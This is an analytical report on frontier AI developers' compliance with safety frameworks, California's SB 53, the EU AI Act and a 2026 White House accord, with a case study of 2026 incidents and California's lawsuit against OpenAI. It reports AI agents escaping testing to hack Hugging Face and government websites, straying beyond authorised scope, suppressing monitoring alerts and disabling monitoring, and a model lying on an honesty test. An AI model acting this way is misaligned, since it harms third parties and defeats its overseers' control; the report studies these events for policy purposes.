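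Withdrawing a commitment in advance also costs a developer less than breaking it. Suppose that a developer has promised to pause, and that a three-month pause would cost it $2 billion in profit. Breaking the promise would cause a scandal that cost it $2.5 billion, so it would keep the promise if those were its only choices. But if it withdrew the promise in advance and explained why, it might lose only $200 million. The threat to its reputation would therefore deter it from breaking the promise but not from withdrawing it. Anthropic withdrew its commitment openly, and nobody outside the company can say whether it would otherwise have had to pause.

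Frequent revisions also make such promises hard to score. Anthropic lists three more versions of its policy between April 2 and May 26, 2026, so a February forecast that the company would obey its policy in June would have needed to specify which version.

### The September 2026 accord

Seven months after that rewrite, developers promised more again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links its language to earlier disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

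1. They monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

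The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalty, puts no federal agency in charge and does not specify what an auditor must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president described the approach as "self-policing". The accord also leaves open who will choose and pay the auditors. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own auditors before the reform there, with poor results.

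The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On December 3, administration officials met with the signatories, who agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also describes the accord as nonbinding. In early December, none of these deadlines had passed.

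### How well the models fit

With no fine to avoid, the basic deterrence model predicts that no developer will publish a framework, but twelve companies did. Adding reputation (R) to the model accounts for this, because a missing document is easy to notice. It also explains why promises that outsiders can't check are vaguer. But nobody measured R for these companies beforehand, so the revised model explains their behaviour only in hindsight.

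| Model | Expected of documents | Expected of a costly promise when rivals advance | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, fine alone | None | Dropped | Wrong about documents; right about Anthropic |
| Deterrence with reputation | Published, with vague promises | Kept only if dropping it costs more | Fits, but R is unmeasured |
| Social licence | Published where the public is watching | Kept if staff or customers object | Fits the documents; unclear for Anthropic |
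| Symbolic compliance | Polished but thin | Rewritten and justified | Fits both |
| Legitimacy | No clear forecast without a law | No clear forecast without a law | Not tested |
| Optimism | Published, but understating the risk | Kept, with the model judged below the threshold | Documents not tested; wrong about Anthropic |

Symbolic compliance fits best, since it predicts that developers will publish frameworks of uneven depth and rewrite a burdensome promise instead of breaking it. The fit would be more impressive if Edelman or one of her followers had published this forecast in 2023, and the evidence about the burdensome promise comes from one decision by one company. OpenAI also paused some of its training later in 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, which a theory of purely symbolic conduct would not have predicted.

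Changes in the number of frameworks with conditions for halting development could soon help show which behavioural models are more accurate. Eight frameworks included such conditions in December 2025. If developers copy one another, or if competition affects them all, that number should fall after Anthropic's change. If Anthropic's decision reflected its own circumstances, the number should stay about the same. California has since made large developers' frameworks enforceable, which complicates the comparison because a company might now delete a promise to avoid being sued over it.

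The accord offers a second test. If compliance is symbolic, nearly all of the six signatories should have a team, an auditor and a board committee by the end of January 2027, and no auditor's finding should delay a release during the following year. If the social licence drives compliance, companies should respond most to findings that staff or journalists hear about. Outsiders will be able to check the appointments easily, but they will learn about the findings only if a company publishes them or somebody leaks them, because the accord sends the auditors' reports to the board.

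## How developers have responded to binding rules

The September 2026 accord sets no penalty for developers who break its promises. California had introduced a penalty for breaking a different set of promises that January, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act in August. Developers had spent more than two years trying to shape such rules, and their lobbying is early evidence of which duties they expected to be expensive.

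### Lobbying on the state laws

Developers disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Meta lobbied against it, arguing that its safety requirements were too broad and could hinder innovation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). OpenAI also opposed the bill and wanted federal regulation instead. Anthropic asked for amendments, won several of them, and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

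The California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry's lobbying still weakened the bill. Anthropic endorsed it because it made developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, left them free to choose their methods and spared smaller companies. xAI took no public position.

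OpenAI wrote to Newsom without naming SB 53. It asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it met federal or European standards, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI had already agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so this change would have left it with few new duties in California. Any company trying to limit its costs would make the same request. Cost can also explain why Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law added little to its costs while requiring its rivals to publish one too.

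Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through three groups, Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. It also pressed for a federal law that would override the states' AI rules. A company loses less goodwill by opposing a safety bill through an association than by opposing it in its own name, so the reputation model would predict lobbying through associations.

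CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This makes compliance with the laws that passed hard to interpret. Suppose legislators consider ten duties, and developers already perform six of them. If lobbyists defeat the other four, developers will comply fully in the first year, whatever the fine and whoever enforces the law.

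OpenAI changed its position in September 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. It called for mandatory national rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills, and Newsom signed two of them the next day, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. The two laws create a state register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to check AI models.

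AI Central suspects self-interest, because the largest developers can afford auditors and compliance departments more easily than smaller rivals can. The incident may also have changed minds inside OpenAI. But the legislature must already have passed the two bills by the time OpenAI changed sides, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting them. Its support would have been better evidence that minds had changed if it had come before the vote.

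### Signing the EU Code

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts of the AI Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Meta still had not signed in January 2026, when Kodama and Chen published their guide.

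Commission guidelines quoted in the guide give developers a practical reason to sign the code. The Commission expects a company that hasn't signed to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also send that company more requests for information and for access to its models.

Suppose these extra demands would cost Ashby $5 million a year and the code's safety chapter would require $3 million of extra work. Ashby would sign the chapter even if it had no respect for the EU and no fear of a fine. If the copyright chapter would cost another $50 million, Ashby would sign only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

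DiMaggio and Powell's theory that organisations copy their peers when they face uncertainty is less accurate here. The code was new, its wording was uncertain, and Meta's most respected rivals were signing, so the theory would have predicted that Meta would sign too, but it did not.

Developers can also respond to a law by delaying or withholding a product where the law applies. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026), in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, note that frontier companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, so it can't be the only cause.

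Some developers would rather write the rules than avoid them. According to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have called for industry-led safety standards. This is to be expected from Edelman's account, in which employers write the standard that judges use to assess them.

### What developers published under SB 53

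Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute still says the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

According to METR, all five developers had already published frameworks voluntarily by December 2025, so a simple prediction that they would continue was correct in every case. The law may have made the documents fuller, but the EU's rules and the models' growing abilities could also have done so.

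Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. She says it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. TensorFeed, a little-known website, reports that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

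A developer can keep ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, separate from its binding framework, without being liable for them. Suppose Ashby's lawyers see a 10% chance that the state will sue over a broken promise in the binding framework. The $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of making the promise, but if the lawsuit would also cost $20 million in fees and lost contracts, that adds another $2 million. Ashby can avoid both by moving the promise to the voluntary policy, though customers may still object if Ashby breaks it.

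Anthropic may also have kept its voluntary policy separate from its binding one for convenience. It often revises the voluntary policy, and California would require it to publish a justification for each material change to a binding one. Because the two were separate, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, it changed a document that SB 53 did not make binding.

The law's other duties are harder to assess. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the state checks their claims. Ten months after the law took effect, the report still treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should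 sort incident reports. It says California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. DiMaggio and Powell's normative process works through moves like these. Officials and developers may come to agree on what counts as adequate compliance because both groups recruit from the same pool of people.

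The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, says it was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it reached that level.

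OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

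OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI that November under unfair competition and public nuisance law, IBTimes UK reports.

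The case fits two of the behavioural models. The symbolic compliance model predicts that a developer will satisfy the wording of its own rule, and OpenAI also explained what its rule's wording meant. The optimism model predicts that a developer will follow the rule but decide that its new AI model falls below the threshold. However, OpenAI's caution about cybersecurity counts against a purely optimistic explanation. Without definitive evidence either way, it assumed that the AI model was dangerous in cybersecurity but not in the other respect. Assuming danger there too would have triggered more safeguards.

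The Midas Project also questioned a release by Google. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations still applied because the mode ran on the older model. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report.

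Gallagher infers that Google had given users the new model for seven days without announcing it. If she is right, Google published its report a week late under SB 53, which requires one with each new model. That would breach a reporting rule, but the model might still have been safe, as Google said it was.

In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any of its own models that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%.

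Anyone could compare xAI's score with its limit, but the argument about OpenAI depends on how a sentence is interpreted. This shows why a developer might prefer to make a vague promise, since it is harder to prove that a vague promise was broken.

### Supervision by the European Commission

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then.

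The office sent its first formal requests later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler and on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

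The recipients of the August requests probably had to reply, though this isn't entirely clear. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, requests for information are legally binding in general, but a company that receives a simple one about certain AI systems need not reply, and risks a fine only if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. The August requests, however, concerned models, and Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine a model provider that fails to comply with a request.

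So far the AI Office has largely followed responsive regulation, starting with informal talks and then sending formal requests to companies that had not taken part. Nielsen and Parker found little sign of such escalation in Australia, so the theory may fit the AI Office better than it fit the regulator they studied. It is too early to say whether the approach works. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the rules had already forced developers to hand over information but gave no details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

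In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's list closely matches the August requests on safety, so these may be the same requests. However, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the office acted on the advice of a scientific panel that Virkkunen had called to a meeting on October 9, which suggests that the requests were new.

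Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, which began during testing. Some say it covers only models already on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say the rules do not cover research and testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during a test but does apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

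The Act's duty to report incidents has a related gap. Article 55 requires the providers of the largest models to report serious incidents, but Article 3 defines these as malfunctions of an AI *system* that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface.

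Suppose one of Ashby's unreleased models copies itself to an outside server during a test and nobody is hurt. Ashby's lawyers could argue that the model was not yet an AI system, and that copying it caused none of the harms listed in the Act. The Code of Practice partly closes this gap, because its signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that hasn't signed the code could still rely on the Act's narrower definition. The symbolic compliance model predicts that companies will interpret the rules so that doubtful incidents like this one don't count.

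In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to consider extending the state's definition of a critical safety incident to loss-of-control incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents, according to *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026). The order suggests that officials doubted whether the existing definition covered the attack.

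The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter Ashby if the chance of paying it is above one in 20. The AI Office has around 125 staff, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough. Developers can see those numbers too, and if they think the office will rarely discover a skipped test, the EU's fine may influence them little more than California's does.

### Forecasts made in advance

Several people wrote forecasts before these events. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that voluntary scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted by Gallagher). They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for frontier models would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns.

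Two forecasts from November 2025 concerned enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) said that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) predicted enforcement by the attorney general, who planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Gallagher later predicted that if Anthropic treated a binding law as an exercise in minimising its commitments, the rest of the industry would copy it.

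| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermle and Leicht: developers will discard inconvenient policies | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept a policy | Right about one important promise |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and suspicion | A watchdog made the first public allegation and the press reported it | Right so far |
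| Jenner & Block: the attorney general will enforce the new AI laws | He sued OpenAI a year later, with claims based on older laws | Half right |
| Gallagher: other developers will copy Anthropic's minimal filing | OpenAI reportedly published a separate legal document | Right about the split; unclear whether the document is thinner |
| Simple guess: developers will keep publishing frameworks | The five largest did | Right |

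Hermle and Leicht deserve the most credit, because they derived their forecast from a theory of what developers' funders want. The economic models rest on the same theory, including its account of competition. But Hermle and Leicht gave no date and did not say how many policies would have to be dropped for their forecast to be correct, so no outcome in 2025 could have proved them wrong. The forecast about how California would enforce its law follows almost directly from the law's text, so a lawyer could have made it without a model of human behaviour.

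None of the four written forecasts includes a probability. If one had put the chance of a lawsuit under SB 53 within a year at 60% and another at 10%, the outcome would have favoured one of them. The forecasts also don't address whether a developer will do expensive safety work that outsiders can't see, which is the point on which the behavioural models disagree most.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described that kind of hidden decision. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. The optimism model was wrong about Anthropic's promise, but Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic did face pressure to judge its models below the threshold, and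 that it removed the promise partly to escape that pressure.

### Why developers obey a law with small fines

Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in enough to cover SB 53's maximum fine for one violation in about 26 minutes. The five largest developers published frameworks anyway. They may have done so to protect their reputations, because publishing had become normal in the industry, or because a framework costs little to write.

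These explanations lead to different forecasts once duties differ in cost and visibility.

| Duty under SB 53 | Cost and visibility | Who should obey | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Cheap; public | A company with any of the three motives | The five largest published |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Cheap; only the state sees them | A company that does whatever is cheap, or that follows norms | Confidential |
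| Apply promised safeguards before a release | Can be costly; partly public | A company that values its reputation enough, or that follows norms | Disputed at OpenAI |
| Investigate doubtful alerts as possible incidents | Costly; hidden | A company that follows norms | Unknown |

Only the first duty, to publish a framework, has a clear compliance record, and that record does not show why developers complied. It does count against one version of the legitimacy model, in which a company obeys rules only if it thinks they are fair. Meta fought SB 1047 and the RAISE Act and refused to sign the Code of Practice, but it published a framework as the other developers did. However, Meta had also published one before any law required it, so habit could explain its conduct as well as obedience could.

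The GPT-5.3-Codex release is the closest thing to a public test of whether a developer will comply with a burdensome duty. Anyone could compare OpenAI's safety report with its framework, and the Midas Project did so within days. If its allegation is correct, OpenAI released the model without safeguards the framework required, and the threat to its reputation was too small to make it add them or delay a model it hoped would regain its lead in coding. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring nothing more, and if that is right, the release did not test compliance with a burdensome duty.

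The last two duties in the table depend on people inside the company. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who manage catastrophic risk and report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of these reports every year, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. A high total would suggest that some staff thought their employers were breaking the law, but a low one could mean either that developers were complying or that staff were afraid to report.

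Researchers would learn more from how developers respond to more burdensome duties. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it left developers free to choose their own methods, and these proposals would take some of that freedom away. If developers backed SB 53 because it imposed little burden, they should oppose the new standards or ask to write them.

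## A case study: the 2026 AI agent incidents and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Because incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, outsiders rarely see what a developer does after something goes wrong. They saw much more in 2026, when AI agents from several developers reached outside computer systems without authorisation during testing. In the most serious case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. What the companies then disclosed, delayed and gave up is better evidence of their motives than a framework published on time.

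### Who told whom, and when

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, writes that OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison drew up a timeline from OpenAI's own presentation at a security conference. In that version, OpenAI had already investigated internally when it contacted Hugging Face and discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI noticed too late to stop the attack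 in both versions, but in the second its own staff get some credit. The difference could also matter legally, since California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident.

OpenAI was slow to release details of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about it at a press event on July 23. The next day, as executives at other AI companies pressed for more information, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. By July 29, Hugging Face had published 23 pages and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first post, according to Fortune. OpenAI gave a fuller account in early August at the Black Hat conference, whose organisers had asked it to speak. Fortune noted that companies usually put such details in a blog post or written report. OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports.

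A company may have good reason to wait, because an early account can be wrong. But the attack also led OpenAI to look for other incidents, and the company found many.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public heard | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models at the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Week of September 21 | Australia's prime minister and OpenAI |
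| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents on US government websites | Summer | September 25 | OpenAI; news outlets named several of the agencies |

In the case of the Australian portal, a government website for healthcare statistics, about three months passed between the breach and the public acknowledgement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach did not appear to have compromised Australians' personal information, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*.

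On September 25, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations whose websites its models might have harmed or whose security controls they might have bypassed. A notice did not necessarily mean that a break-in had occurred. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI said it would generally withhold the organisations' names where this protected them, but that they could identify themselves. Reporters soon named several federal agencies, and OpenAI confirmed to Metz and colleagues that its models had used public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the review had gone more slowly than he would like. By early October the company had notified over 100 organisations and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data, according to SGGP's *OpenAI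 cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, a Vietnamese news report.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The Turkish news service Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches before the press reported them, but perhaps only because OpenAI's announcement had given it a reason to check its own tests. Metz and colleagues also attribute hacks to models from Google DeepMind and Meta.

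AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The deterrence model with reputation can explain this pattern. Suppose Ashby finds that one of its agents has damaged a stranger's website. Disclosing the incident would cost Ashby $20 million in lost business, and hiding it would cost $50 million if somebody exposed it. Hiding it therefore costs less on average if the chance of exposure is below 40%. The website's owner has records of the agent's visit, so the chance might be 60%, and Ashby would disclose the incident. For an incident inside Ashby's own network, the chance might be 5%, and Ashby would hide it.

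OpenAI did not always behave this way. In early October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this on their own, although an employee might have leaked it.

### What California alleges

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, and sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it tested its models, and let agents enter other people's systems without permission.

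The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, IBTimes UK reports. The state is seeking penalties and repayment of profits. It also wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

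Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted news report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of those policies was the continuous monitoring that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for. If OpenAI overlooked warnings because it had grown used to harmless ones, the case would resemble Vaughan's account of Challenger, but it could also have missed them because nobody was monitoring the agents.

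Bonta also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from models it is testing. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since testing with safeguards on can fail, as Larkfield's two-day test did because the safeguards were still on. A developer that removes them needs a secure place to test, so the stronger part of the state's case concerns containment and monitoring.

According to the state, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is more credible because it comes from OpenAI, but IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor.

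Bonta's allegation most relevant to the behavioural models is that OpenAI refused during his investigation to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He writes that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, when OpenAI still expected its review to take months. A slow review could explain why the company had not found every incident, but not why it would refuse to describe those it already knew about.

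OpenAI disputes this account. When the subpoena arrived, its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. After the state sued, he described the company's effort to understand the incidents as "extensive and transparent" and said the state appeared to be singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will keep doing so.

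The incidents at other developers support Pusateri's point that the problem is widespread. However, they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, because competition could have led every developer to test too hastily. Other developers were also under scrutiny. Bonta had said in September that his team was looking very closely at Anthropic too (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry (Singh, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

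No court had ruled on the allegations by November 17, but the lawsuit may still affect what developers disclose, because Bonta used OpenAI's admissions against it, including its October report about disabled monitoring. If Ashby concludes that a candid report now costs it $35 million instead of $20 million, it will hide incidents with up to a 70% chance of exposure. The deterrence model predicts fewer voluntary disclosures after this case, unless the court also raises the cost of withholding information.

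### Why the state might prefer an older law

The first page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Accounts by Reuters, the Associated Press and AFP describe only claims under consumer protection and nuisance law. SB 53 could still support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under that law.

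The amount of the fines does not explain the choice. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 penalty would come to

80 × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

SB 53 would allow penalties of up to $80 million for 80 violations by a single developer. The older law could produce a much larger total only if the court counted violations differently. For example, if OpenAI had misled a million customers and the court counted each customer as a violation, each defendant would face $2.5 billion in penalties.

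The older laws more likely appealed to the state because they cover more conduct. SB 53 requires developers to report an incident without harm such as death or injury only if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened during an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exclusion probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of security, not deception. But the state would still have to prove both the deception and the higher risk to show that OpenAI had to report the attack. Under consumer protection law, the state instead has to prove that OpenAI misled people or did business unfairly.

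The same reasoning applies to the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI reportedly published a separate document for its legal duties, which could let it argue that its voluntary policy is not enforceable under SB 53. But a company can mislead customers with any public promise, including one in a voluntary policy. Ashby's lawyers moved a promise into a voluntary policy to avoid a lawsuit, and they may have gained less protection than they expected.

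An established consumer law may also be easier to defend against the federal government. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and a court could strike down SB 53 without striking down a law that applies to every business. All these reasons are inferences from the laws and their context. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department is ready to enforce two new laws on chatbots and AI toys, but does not mention SB 53.

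Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, but private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under that law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A deterrence forecast that counts only the attorney general's staff would therefore underestimate p, the chance of a sanction.

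### The pauses and the shelved model

Developers also took costly steps that no regulator had ordered. OpenAI paused training of its latest models on September 25, hours after disclosing the incidents involving federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second pause in three months, after one that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

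Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The September pause was short. It ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the state's complaint. Six days may have been long enough to add the safeguards, or OpenAI may have resumed early, and outsiders can't easily tell which. But even a short pause can be expensive in a close race. In the earlier example, a three-week lead was worth $500 million to Ashby. At that rate, six days cost

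$500 million × 6/21 ≈ $143 million

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million could not have persuaded Ashby to give that up.

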